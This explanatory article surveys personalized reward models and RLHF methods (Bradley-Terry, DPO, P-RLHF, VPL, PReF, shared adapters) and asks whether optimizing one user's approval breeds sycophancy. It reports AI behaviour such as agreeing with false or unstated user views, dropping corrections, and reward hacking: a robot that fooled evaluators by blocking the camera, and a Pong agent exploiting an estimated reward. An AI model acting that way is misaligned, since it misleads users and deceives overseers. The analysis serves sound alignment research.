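# Personalized reward models and RLHF: does training on one person's approval teach an AI to agree with them?

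## Learning what one person approves of

A reward model is a program that scores an answer by predicting how much people will approve of it. To train one, developers of AI assistants have people read two answers to the same prompt and pick one, and the model learns to score the picked answer higher. The developers then adjust the assistant to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it is a standard step in turning a language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that people find helpful.

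An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score whoever reads it. In a personalized reward model, the score also depends on the reader, so a terse answer full of equations can score high for an engineer and low for someone who doesn't know the math. This helps an assistant adapt to what different people want. But if a person tends to approve of answers that share their beliefs, an assistant tuned to that person's approval may end up repeating those beliefs. Researchers disagree about how predictable that outcome is.

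"Approval" here means only what a person's ratings and choices express at the moment of judging. A patient may pick the reassuring answer today and wish next month that they had read the blunt one, but the reward model is trained only on today's choice.

### From choices to a score

Most reward models rest on a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the chance that a person prefers A to B as

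P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning. If A scores one point higher, its chance is 73 percent, and with a lead of three points it is 95 percent. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

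During training, the developers know which option each person picked, so they adjust the scores until the formula gives those choices high probability. A neural network computes the scores from the text, so it can also score answers that nobody has rated. Christiano and colleagues asked people for choices instead of marks because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing than when marking. They also assumed that one choice in ten is random, because people make mistakes even when the better option is obvious.

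This formula depends only on the differences between scores. A difference measures how reliably a person picks one answer over another, not how strongly they prefer it. Someone who always picks the polite answer over the curt one may barely care which one they get.

### From a score to an assistant

Researchers call the language model that writes the answers the policy, and they describe it by the probability that it gives to each possible answer. Tuning changes those probabilities. The usual aim has two parts: make the average score as high as possible, and pay a penalty for every step away from the policy's starting behaviour. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that chases an estimate too far can end up somewhere silly. Christiano and colleagues saw this happen in a test where a program that knew the real game score made the choices in place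 of a human judge. When they collected all the choices at the start and then let training run, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, and it kept up the same volley forever. (Their own remedy was to keep asking for fresh feedback during training.)

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact best policy for this two-part aim. Each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e raised to the answer's score divided by β, a number that sets the weight of the penalty. The results are then rescaled to add up to one. Suppose the policy starts out writing a gentle answer 20 percent of the time and a blunt one 80 percent of the time, and the gentle answer scores one point higher. With β at 1, the gentle answer's share rises to 40 percent. With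 β at a quarter, it rises to 93 percent. The person's taste and the reward model are the same in both cases, but the optimization pressure differs, that is, how strongly tuning pushes the policy toward high scores and away from where it began.

A simpler method, best-of-N, leaves the policy unchanged. The system draws N answers, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score, so a larger N selects more strongly for what the reward model prefers. If the policy writes a certain kind of answer only one time in ten, but the reward model always ranks that kind on top, the user sees it 10 percent of the time when N is 1 and about 81 percent of the time when N is 16. Both methods can make some of the policy's existing answers more common, but neither can produce an answer to which the starting policy gives zero probability.

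### What pooling throws away

Most RLHF pools the choices of many raters. Suppose that 60 of 100 people prefer a direct answer and 40 prefer one full of caveats, a split that Gârbacea (2026) uses as an illustration in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. Li and colleagues prove that the best-fitting reward model predicts the vote share, giving the direct answer a 60 percent chance of being preferred. If each person's preference is firm, that prediction is off by 40 points for the majority and 60 for the minority. Li and colleagues also show that the error in such a split is always larger for the minority, and that it increases as the majority grows. An assistant strongly optimized for this reward will write direct answers for everybody.

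Pooling also discards how strongly people want things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but the information may determine whether poorer students can afford college. As an invented example, suppose four students in five are rich, and the information is worth ten points to a poor student and minus one to a rich student, who finds it annoying. The average benefit is 1.2 points per student, but answers that include the information lose four comparisons in five, so the reward model learns to score them lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled training generally ranks answers by their average chance of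 beating the alternatives, a voting rule known as the Borda count. They also prove that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the average benefit.

They call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a person's choice but isn't given to the reward model as an input. The rater's identity is one example, and "personalized" essentially just means that the model is given this identity as an input. This does help the forty people who wanted caveats. Li and colleagues accept that treating everyone alike may be reasonable for things that people want in common, such as accuracy and safety, but they object to it on matters where people differ.

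However, knowing who made a choice does not reveal why they made it. Siththaranjan and colleagues count the day of the week and lapses of judgement among the hidden contexts, which remain even when all the data come from one person.

### One trainer, one judge

Learning from a single person's approval is older than RLHF for language models. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) described TAMER, a system in which a person watched an agent play and pressed one key to reward it and another to punish it. TAMER built a model of that person's key presses and chose whichever move the model predicted would earn the most reward. Nine people trained Tetris agents this way, and by the third game their agents were clearing about 66 lines on average. Christiano and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which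 they made themselves in less than an hour. But contractors gave most of the feedback on that study's standard tasks, and for some Atari games several contractors labelled a single run, so not every early system learned from one person.

OpenAI's post announcing the project, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object. The evaluators approved because it looked to them as if the robot was grasping it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped the evaluators judge depth. In Tetris, likewise, Knox and Stone could check the trainer's approval against the number of lines cleared. There is often no such outside measure for an answer about rent control or a quarrel with a sister.

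### What a personal reward can pick up

A reward model can learn several things at once from one person's past choices, but only some of them raise the concern that training will teach an AI to agree with that person's beliefs.

The most harmless thing to learn from a person's approval is their taste in form, such as length, tone, formality, and how much mathematics to include. When an assistant learns to write short paragraphs for someone who likes them, it isn't making a claim about the world.

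A reward model can also learn to favour agreement with views that the user states in the prompt. An answer agrees in this sense if it endorses a view the user has stated or is known to hold, whether or not the view is right. For example, if a user writes that antibiotics will clear up their cold and asks which one to request, such a model would score an answer that recommends an antibiotic higher than one that explains why none will help. A model trained on many people's pooled choices can learn this too, because the view is in the prompt. A personalized model can also learn how much a particular user likes being agreed with.

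A personalized reward model, unlike a pooled one, can favour agreement with views inferred from the person's history. Suppose a user has for months preferred answers critical of rent control, and now asks a neutral question about housing policy. The prompt doesn't reveal the user's opinion, so a pooled model has no basis for favouring the answer that matches it. A personalized model does, and the user may never notice that the assistant took a side on their behalf.

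A preference for direct answers over caveats can affect more than form, because corrections are often phrased as caveats. Gârbacea treats this preference as a legitimate difference between people, but a person who consistently rewards brisk, cheerful answers could train a model to leave out corrections without ever rewarding agreement itself.

An assistant should agree with a user who is right, such as one who writes that antibiotics do nothing for a cold. Sycophancy is agreement where the case called for correction, qualification or resistance, so measuring it requires judging the user's claim as well as counting how often the assistant agrees. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) presents a test called SycoDrift that labels every user claim for its validity, its stakes and how open the question is, so that a grader can tell appropriate agreement from sycophancy. *OP-Bench* (2026),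 a test for assistants that remember their users, counts an assistant as sycophantic when it accepts a false statement, confirms a memory that is not in its store, or consistently takes the user's side in moral or social dilemmas whatever the circumstances. A single answer is little evidence of this last behavior, since the user may have been right, so a tester has to change the circumstances and see whether the assistant's verdict ever changes with them.

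An assistant can therefore use what it knows about someone's opinions without being sycophantic. In political discussions, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) recommends that models recognize the user's views and also bring in other perspectives where appropriate.

### "Almost inevitably", or manageable

Tolety, Mika and colleagues argue in *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment* that naively maximizing personalization with today's methods "will almost inevitably induce sycophantic behavior". They reason that people may naturally prefer answers that are simple, confirm their beliefs and validate their feelings. Thumbs-up buttons and continued use record those preferences, so agreeing with users earns a good training signal more reliably than correcting them, even if nobody intends this. They compare it to social media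 feeds, which companies tuned for engagement and which, by their account, produced echo chambers as a side effect.

They expect the least trouble with factual questions, where a true answer exists and personalization can only change the style, and the most with subjective ones, where nobody can easily tell a considerate answer from one that just repeats the user's view. They leave open whether agreeing with a harmless opinion is sycophantic when there is no truth of the matter. But they argue against relying on users to notice the flattery and leave, because the difference between helpful adaptation and reinforced bias is often too unclear for one person to see, and an employee whose company provides only one model can't switch to another.

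Tolety and colleagues do not oppose personalization, however. They want training that penalizes excessive agreement and controls that let users ask for more dissent. Their claim is also more conditional than the famous phrase suggests. They say that a model will learn sycophancy if the signals used to steer it primarily reward agreement. Their argument depends mostly on that condition, which is a claim about people, and their paper supports it with citations and an analogy rather than an experiment of its own.

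Gârbacea argues that models should learn individual preferences because pooling them already does harm. One reward for everybody serves an "average user" who does not exist, and it repeatedly fails the same minorities. Gârbacea grants that personalization brings filter bubbles, manipulation and what the paper calls value lock-in, where a system satisfies people's current values so comfortably that they stop revising them. But Gârbacea considers these risks "real but manageable", and the harms of refusing to personalize "certain and ongoing". Gârbacea proposes managing the risks by limiting what may vary. Style, tone and level of detail can follow the user, value-laden topics need safeguards, and factual accuracy stays the same for everyone. Gârbacea also answers the charge that personalized systems will manipulate people by arguing that pushing everyone toward the majority's preferences is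 manipulation too.

The two position papers agree more than their titles suggest. Neither defends unrestrained optimization of approval, and neither doubts that it could reinforce what a person already believes. They disagree about how strong this effect is and how easily designers can limit it. Gârbacea's bounds look sensible as policy, but they require distinguishing approval of an answer's tone from approval of its conclusion, and the data do not contain that distinction. A choice between two answers records which one the person preferred but not why, and a reward model fitted to such choices combines both kinds of approval in one score. Neither paper measures how often people reward agreement they should not have received or how strongly the tuning then optimizes for the score, and the size of the problem depends on both.

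## Estimating a personal reward from a few ratings

Most people who use an assistant rate very few of its answers. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) gathered data on 854 chatbot users to test personalized reward models. They dropped everyone with fewer than five comparisons, but the median user from one of their two sources, the website Chatbot Arena, had still compared only seven pairs of answers. Developers usually train an ordinary reward model on thousands of comparisons or more. Methods for personalizing a reward model therefore also use other people's ratings. They differ mainly in how much they learn from those ratings and how much they estimate separately for each person.

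### One model per person

The obvious approach, training a separate reward model on each person's choices, leads to overfitting. A neural network has far more adjustable numbers than the person has ratings, so it can reproduce every choice for the wrong reasons. Suppose someone has made ten choices, and the model can detect 5,000 features of a text that have nothing to do with their taste, such as how often the word "however" appears. Each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of favouring the chosen answer all ten times by luck, so about five of them will. A model that relies on those five will predict the eleventh choice no better than a coin flip would.

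Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, tried the approach as a baseline, and it performed poorly. Their own method, which shares most of the model across people, needed about 25 times less data from each user to reach the same performance.

### A learned description of each person

Li and colleagues train one language model for everybody and give each user an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Their method, P-RLHF, puts the embedding before the prompt, like a few extra words (ten in their first experiments). Each embedding is the sum of a generic part, the same for all users, and a personal offset. Training can use everyone's data to fit the generic part to shared tastes, so one person's ratings only have to determine the offset. In a second version, each embedding is a weighted mixture of 10 or 100 prototypes,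 which leaves even fewer numbers to estimate per person.

P-RLHF doesn't need a separate reward model. It builds on direct preference optimization, or DPO, which turns around the previous section's formula for the best policy to give

score = β · log(new probability / starting probability) + a constant,

and the constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it drops out when we compare two answers. A tuned policy therefore contains its own reward model. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy directly on people's choices. The personalized version, P-DPO, counts every choice twice, and minimizes the average of

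−[α · log sigmoid(β · d_u) + (1 − α) · log sigmoid(β · d_0)].

Here d_u is the increase in the chosen answer's log probability from tuning, minus the increase in the rejected answer's, when the policy receives user u's embedding. d_0 is the same quantity when the policy receives only the generic embedding, and α sets the balance between the two. The second half of the formula trains the policy to handle new users, who get the generic embedding. They can describe themselves in words, but their first few ratings have no effect until someone trains an offset for them.

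Li and colleagues tested this on PRISM, a dataset of conversations and ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. P-DPO's answers beat those of ordinary DPO in 62 to 66 percent of cases, even though both models had the same written information about each user, so the ratings must have helped. However, GPT-4o judged the answers by playing the part of each user, and the test covered only 76 prompts from 20 people, with ties counted as wins for both models.

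In another test, Li and colleagues simulated ten raters of Reddit summaries, three of whom always preferred the shorter of two. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference that never varies implies an infinite difference in score, so the ideal summary for those three is empty. The tuned model returned empty summaries for them, although its training data contained none. Li and colleagues count this as correct extrapolation, and for the simulated raters it is, but a real person who likes short summaries would presumably still want some words. The same problem could arise with agreement. If someone always picks whichever of two reasonable answers agrees with them more, a reward fitted to their choices may rank highest an answer that agrees with everything they say, even though they have never approved of such an answer.

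### Inferring the person from their choices

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced VPL, a method that can represent a new person's preferences without further training. They train an encoder and a conditional reward together. The encoder takes a few pairs of answers that one person has compared, along with their choices, and produces a latent user variable z, a short list of numbers that represents that person's preferences. The conditional reward r(x, y, z) scores answer y to prompt x for someone with those preferences. When a new user arrives, the system runs their first few choices through the encoder and uses the resulting z from then on. Poddar and colleagues compare this to a short survey of two to eight questions.

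The encoder doesn't produce a single z. For each number in the list it gives a mean and a spread, so it can express uncertainty about the person. Training then maximizes, on average over users,

log P(the person's choices, given z) − λ · KL(encoder's distribution for z, prior).

The first term favours values of z that predict what the person chose. The second is a penalty, with weight λ, on the distance between the encoder's distribution and a fixed prior, usually a bell curve centred on zero. (KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.) Without this penalty, the encoder could give every person in the training data a unique code and memorize their answers. The penalty grows as z moves away from the centre, so the encoder should move it only when the person's choices justify it.

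VPL's original results were strong, but the raters were simulated. Poddar and colleagues created two types of rater, one who always prefers the more helpful answer and one who always prefers the more honest one, and kept only the pairs of answers on which the two disagree. A pooled reward model built on GPT-2 predicted 50 percent of choices correctly, as any pooled model would when the raters always disagree and are equally common. VPL predicted 75 percent. With four types of rater, VPL predicted 61 percent and the pooled model 53 percent.

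In their experiments, Poddar and colleagues also found that the size of the scores varied enormously between values of z, because choices reveal only differences in score and nothing keeps the sizes comparable. If one user's scores are ten times larger, then when a policy is trained to maximize them, the same penalty for departing from the starting policy restrains it only a tenth as much. The researchers fixed this by replacing each score with the answer's average chance of beating other answers, which always lies between 0 and 1.

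Kim and Kim (2026) later found a more basic weakness in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which is that VPL often stops using z altogether. The conditional reward takes in the full text of both answers, which is enough to predict many choices, so ignoring z reduces accuracy only a little. If the encoder also gives everybody the same z, equal to the prior, the penalty falls to zero. Training can settle into this state, known as posterior collapse, and produce an ordinary pooled reward model with an unused input. With four types of simulated rater, VPL collapsed for both language models and at every penalty weight they tried. With the larger model, its accuracy was 57.1 percent, compared with 57.4 percent for the pooled model.

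They diagnosed the problem by inventing an opposite for each user, someone who rejects every answer that the user chose and chooses every answer that the user rejected. When VPL works, the opposite's z has means with the signs reversed and about the same spread. When it has collapsed, the two come out identical. Their method, Swap-guided Preference Learning, makes three changes:

- An extra training term pushes the encoder to give each user and their opposite mirrored means and equal spreads.
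- A further transformation turns the bell curve for z into a more flexible shape. The information that reverses in the opposite user can only shift z, and the information that stays the same can only stretch it, which helps to keep the mirror image intact.
- The conditional reward gives z more influence when the person's choices send a clear signal and less when they don't.

The new method never collapsed in Kim and Kim's tests. With four types of rater, it raised accuracy to 62.2 percent, about five points above the pooled model. With two types, the gain was only about one point. These gains are much smaller than those Poddar and colleagues reported, but the numbers aren't directly comparable, because the pooled model scored 62 percent on Kim and Kim's version of the two-type test and 50 percent on the original. Both studies used simulated raters, each with a single goal such as honesty.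 Neither shows how well a handful of choices would reveal the preferences of a real person, whose goals are mixed and whose choices are less consistent.

### A few weights on shared scores

Another way to cope with scarce data is to fix in advance the ways in which people can differ. In the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, called PReF, the reward for user u is

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_u1 · φ1(x, y) + w_u2 · φ2(x, y) + …

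The functions φ1, φ2 and so on are base rewards, which score an answer the same way for everyone, and the weights w_u measure how much user u cares about each. Once the base rewards are fixed, a new user's ratings are needed only to estimate a few weights. This is a logistic regression, a standard statistical problem with a single best solution. On PRISM, using more than six base rewards improved accuracy only slightly.

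Shenfeld and colleagues learn the base rewards from ratings instead of writing them by hand. They arrange the ratings in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers, then look for the small set of base rewards and weights that best reproduces the table. This requires many people to have rated the same pairs, which is rare in real data, so they used ratings from language models playing human raters. When they asked GPT-4 to name some of the learned base rewards, it gave labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

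PReF also selects its questions. Each time the user answers, it finds the combination of weights that is most uncertain and has a language model write two responses that differ as much as possible in that combination. Fifteen questions selected this way were as informative as more than forty random ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues say in their abstract that 10 responses from a user are enough. In their experiment based on PRISM, with a language model as the judge, answers personalized after 10 responses beat unpersonalized ones 80 percent of the time. They also had 28 volunteers compare 30 pairs of answers each. PReF learned from the first 15 comparisons and was tested on the last 15, but the volunteers didn't know about this split. In the last 15, they preferred the personalized answer to GPT-4o's default answer 67 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 57 to 77.

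This is good evidence that at most 15 minutes of clicking can improve an assistant for real people. But the test compared PReF's answers with GPT-4o's default answers, not with answers tailored to other volunteers. If most of the volunteers liked shorter answers than GPT-4o gives, for example, part of the 67 percent reflects a shared taste. The base rewards in this test also came from simulated users with traits such as a preference for long or short answers, so the result gives little evidence about whether PReF would learn a person's preference for answers that share their opinions.

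### Clarity or agreement?

A few ratings can mislead such a model, as in this made-up example. Suppose there are two base rewards, φ = (clarity, agreement with the user's view), each either 0 or 1. Ana cares only about clarity, with weights (2, 0), and Ben cares only about agreement, with weights (0, 2).

Ana and Ben now each compare a clear answer that agrees with them, (1, 1), with a muddled one that disagrees, (0, 0). The difference in score is w1 + w2, which is 2 for both, so each has an 88 percent chance of picking the first answer. Picking it shows only that w1 + w2 is probably positive. We can't distinguish Ana from Ben using pairs like this, however many they rate.

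A method still has to choose weights. PReF adds a penalty on large weights, which favours splitting the credit evenly, so after many such ratings it would put both users close to (1, 1). Ana's reward model now predicts that she'll prefer a clear answer that agrees with her to an equally clear one that corrects her 73 percent of the time, when she is actually indifferent. An assistant tuned to this reward would start to agree with Ana more than the facts warrant, only because the well-written answers she liked happened to agree with her. Ben's model underestimates his preference for agreement, predicting the same 73 percent when the true figure is 88, because it attributes some of his choices to clarity.

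A choice between a clear correction, (1, 0), and a muddled answer that agrees, (0, 1), is far more informative, because the difference in score is now w1 − w2. Ana picks the correction 88 percent of the time and Ben 12 percent, so the choice is evidence of which weight is larger, but not of whether the smaller weight is zero. Someone with weights of (3, 1) would pick the correction as often as Ana, but would favour agreement whenever two answers are equally clear. Ana also picks the muddled answer about one time in eight, so a single question of this kind can wrongly suggest that she gives agreement more weight.

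PReF's way of choosing questions would help with this. After several choices between (1, 1) and (0, 0), the most uncertain combination of weights is w1 − w2, so PReF would next offer a choice like (1, 0) against (0, 1). Ratings from ordinary use aren't collected this way. Ryan and colleagues use the term "preference attribution" for the general problem that a choice doesn't show why the person made it.

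However, well-chosen questions help only if the model has separate base rewards for clarity and agreement, and training doesn't guarantee that. If the people in the original table who valued clarity also tended to value agreement, a model with few base rewards may combine the two, and then no choice of weights can give Ana what she wants.

Base rewards take the prompt and the answer as input, but not the user's identity. A base reward can therefore measure agreement with a view the user has just stated, but not with an unstated one. To favour answers critical of rent control for a user who dislikes it but hasn't said so, the model needs a base reward that tracks criticism of rent control, or something close to it such as a left-right scale, and a weight for that user with the right sign. With only six base rewards, the model will probably capture broad political leanings before opinions on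 housing.

### Shared adapters and shared starting points

*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allows people to differ in more ways than a few weights can express. It uses adapters, small sets of extra parameters that modify a large fixed model. A layer of the model is a grid of numbers with d1 rows and d2 columns, and an adapter adds to it the product of two thin grids, B (d1 by k) and W (k by d2), where k is small. All users share B, but each user u has their own W_u. B captures the directions in which people's reward models tend to differ, and W_u determines how user u's model differs along them.

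For a layer with 4,096 rows and columns and k = 8, a fully separate model has about 16.8 million numbers to fit per person, and a separate adapter has 65,536. The shared version has 32,768 per person, plus another 32,768 in B, which everybody's data help to fit. Liu and colleagues prove that sharing B also reduces the number of ratings each person must supply to reach a given accuracy. With full tuning, that number grows in proportion to d1 · d2. With a shared B and N users, it grows in proportion to k · (d1/N + d2), ignoring slower-growing factors, so each additional user reduces the number of ratings the others must supply.

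Describing a person's taste with only k shared directions leaves an error that more ratings cannot remove. The error depends on how much of their taste lies outside those directions, so it is small for people who differ from the average in common ways and larger for people with unusual preferences. In experiments on Reddit summaries, the shared adapters correctly predicted 74.7 percent of choices with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, compared with 73.3 percent for the best earlier method. But these experiments used the five people who had rated the most summaries in the dataset, so they don't show how well the method works after only ten ratings.

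*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) again uses weights on base rewards, but learns a better starting point for estimating them. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling, trains for adapting to new users. In each round, it takes some users and splits each user's ratings into two parts. It adjusts the weights to the first part with a single small step from a common starting point, then checks how well the adjusted weights predict the second part. It uses the errors on the second part to improve the starting point and the base rewards, so that a single step leads to better predictions in later rounds. Users whose ratings are still predicted badly count for more in this correction, which keeps the method from serving only the typical user.

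Without a good starting point, even a model with two weights per person can overfit. Cai and colleagues used two base rewards, and when they trained each person's weights independently, accuracy on PRISM fell from 64.8 to 63.1 percent, below the 64.4 percent of a model with no personalization.

The best version of Meta Reward Modeling reached 65.3 percent, so knowing who was choosing improved accuracy by about one point. On Reddit summaries, where Cai and colleagues gave the model 50 ratings from each new user, the gain was closer to two points. For the tenth of PRISM users it predicted worst, one version of the method was right only 38 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Some of that is chance, because each person had only a few test conversations and the worst tenth was picked by its results. Still, these results come from real people's ratings, and they are weaker than the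 results for simulated users. When a personalized model beats the pooled one by only one point, most of its predictions for a person are the same ones it would make for anyone else.

If people on average give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, the common starting point learned from those ratings will reflect that preference, and so will P-RLHF's generic embedding. A new user who dislikes flattery would begin with a reward model that scores it highly, and would have to correct the model through their own ratings.

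### History as text, and history as weights

Some methods describe the person in words. SynthesizeMe, the method of Ryan and colleagues, first asks a language model to guess which of two answers a user preferred and to explain why. It discards the explanations that came with wrong guesses, tests ten random sets of the rest, and keeps the set that best predicts some held-out choices by the same user. The language model then uses these explanations to write a short persona of the user. Finally, the method picks a few of the user's past choices as examples and gives them, along with the persona, to a language model acting as the judge.

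On Chatbot Arena data, this raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 53.7 to 61.6 percent, with a margin of error of about four points on each figure. Ryan and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by keeping only pairs on which several automatic judges disagreed. With a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 56.7 to 62.0 percent, but the examples alone gave the same result, and the persona alone scored slightly below the model without any personalization. So the persona doesn't always account for the gain. Still, a user can read a persona and object to it, which nobody can do with a list of numbers. But the check on held-out choices only tests whether an explanation predicts well. If every clear answer in Ana's history also agreed with her, a persona describing her as liking clarity and one describing her as liking to hear she's right would both pass.

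Hyunji Nam, Yanming Wan and colleagues introduced a related method, PLUS, in 2025. It uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write the user summaries that the reward model relies on. Kim and Kim cite that work as evidence that compressing a person's rich, text-based history into a single list of numbers remains very hard.

The simplest text-based method puts the person's past choices straight into the prompt, without summarizing them. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether those choices affect the predictions of reward models that work this way. They took cases that the model had predicted correctly, reversed the labels in the person's history so that each rejected answer became the chosen one, and ran the model again. The reversed history describes someone with the opposite tastes, but about 86 percent of the predictions stayed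 the same.

The models did use the history. On data from two types of simulated rater, including it raised one model's training accuracy from 48 to 97 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as the topics of the person's earlier questions. If that's right, such a reward model could infer someone's opinions from what they ask about, regardless of which answers they approved. It might estimate nearly the same reward for two users who keep asking about rent control, even if one always picks answers that defend it and the other always picks answers that attack it.

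Their remedy, P-TTT, writes the choices into the model's weights. For each past pair, it takes the model's internal representations of the two answers, k_chosen and k_rejected, which are long lists of numbers. It then changes a small set of fast weights, so called because the system updates them for each user on the spot, by adding

η · v · (k_chosen − k_rejected)ᵀ,

where v is a direction derived from the one that the model associates with high scores, and η sets the size of the step. When a new answer with representation k comes in, the fast weights push it along v by η times the sum of (k_chosen − k_rejected) · k over all past pairs. An answer that resembles what the person chose more than what they rejected therefore moves toward a higher score, and reversing every label reverses the push. The update takes one pass through the model, with no further training. Wang and colleagues report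 gains of up to 5.85 percentage points in accuracy over the best existing methods.

P-TTT makes the reward depend on which answer the person chose, but it can't determine why they chose it. Suppose the representation has only the two features from the example, clarity and agreement. After the person chooses (1, 1) over (0, 0) three times, the fast weights add the same amount, 3η, to the reward for a clear correction and for a muddled agreement.

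## Turning a personal reward into a personal assistant

A personal reward model only scores answers, so by itself it doesn't change what the user reads. Developers can use the scores to choose among finished answers or to steer the policy as it writes. They can also train an adapter for each user, or keep training the policy on each user's replies for as long as they use it. These approaches differ in the resources they need and in what counts as approval.

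### Steering at answer time

Best-of-N requires no further training, but the user has to wait while the system writes several answers and scores them with their reward model. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) consider this too slow for personalized writing and favour reward-guided decoding, which writes a single answer.

A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. At every step, reward-guided decoding takes the few tokens that the policy makes most likely and picks the token v with the highest

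log P(v) + w · r_u(text so far, plus v).

Here P(v) is the policy's probability for the token, r_u is the reward model for user u, and the weight w sets the optimization pressure. Suppose an answer so far ends with "On balance, rent control", and the policy gives "helps" a 60 percent probability and "hurts" 40 percent. Without the reward, the system would pick "helps". If this user's reward is one point higher for the text with "hurts", a weight of 0.5 is enough to make the system pick "hurts" instead, and the rest of the answer then has to fit that conclusion.

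However, developers usually train reward models on finished answers, and here the reward model has to score unfinished ones. It may rank finished answers well and still give poor guidance about the next word.

In both methods, "approval" means the past choices that the personal reward model learned from. Neither method changes the policy's weights, so a developer can reduce the pressure or turn it off at any time.

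### An adapter for each user

Developers could instead run the full RLHF procedure once per user, but Rezk and colleagues call this computationally infeasible for large numbers of users. Reinforcement learning is often unstable and takes far more computation than steering, and the operator would have to store and load separate weights for each user.

Those weights usually take the form of a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Liu and colleagues used the same kind of adapter, the product of two thin grids of numbers, for reward models, but here it modifies the policy. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, argue that most of what such an adapter contains isn't personal. They examined adapters from an earlier method, OPPU, which had trained a separate set of 4.19 million numbers for each user. They extracted 32 directions in which one group of users' adapters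 tended to change the model. Those directions accounted for 54 to 68 percent of the changes in other people's adapters (measured by squared size), while 32 random directions accounted for less than 1 percent.

Their own method, LINEUP, therefore learns the common part once. It trains a bank of 32 small adapters, called factors, on many users together. For a new user, the system selects candidate factors that suit the person's history, then combines four of them in proportions that depend on the current request. Finally, it adds a correction inside the network,

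h′ = h + a · V · c_u,

where h is the network's internal state at some point in the text, V is a grid shared by all users, and a determines where in the text the correction applies. Only c_u, a code of eight numbers, is trained for the individual user. It takes up 16 bytes. For 1,024 users, Sui and colleagues calculate a total of about 151 megabytes, shared parts included, compared with 8.6 gigabytes for OPPU.

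LINEUP had the best average score on all 12 measures across six tasks, but its eight-number code for each person contributed little to that result. On one classification task, a model without personalization was right 47.0 percent of the time. Adding the shared factors raised this to 63.4 percent, and adding the eight numbers raised it to 64.5 percent. So the 2026 argument holds for what has to be trained per user, but most of the personalization comes from using the person's history to select shared factors.

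In these tests, OPPU and LINEUP learn from records of what a person did, such as the titles a researcher gave their own papers, rather than from the person's approval. They are trained to produce what that person would have produced. This could also lead them to agree with that person, because what someone would write about rent control includes their opinion of it.

A per-user LoRA doesn't always require per-user training. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trains a hypernetwork, a neural network whose output is the weights of another network. It turns examples of a user's requests and the responses they wanted into an embedding, then uses that to compute all the grids of a LoRA. This works on a phone because running the hypernetwork takes much less memory than training an adapter. The compute-intensive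 training happens once, on a server, and again uses desired responses rather than ratings. The developers generate a LoRA from some of a user's examples, test it on others from the same user, and adjust the hypernetwork to reduce the errors.

### Turning complaints into training pairs

Few people rate an assistant's answers, but many reply to them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort users' messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27 percent were opening requests and 40 percent were new requests later in a conversation. Another 26.5 percent asked for the same task again with some feedback, such as "i said 2000 + word" after an essay that was too short. Only 1.25 percent expressed praise or satisfaction, so by this count requests to change an answer were about 21 times as common as positive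 feedback.

Their method, RLHI (reinforcement learning from human interaction), uses these conversations in two ways. Both begin with a persona, a list of up to five points about how the user likes the assistant to respond. A language model writes this list from the user's past messages.

In User-Guided Rewrites, the model revises its earlier answer in light of the user's complaint. The revision becomes the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. In User-Based Rewards, which also works for requests where the user didn't reply to the answer, the model writes 64 answers and an existing reward model scores them with the persona as part of its input. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. In both cases, Jin and colleagues train on the pairs with DPO, including the persona in the prompt. They train one model for all users, so only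 the persona personalizes the assistant's answers.

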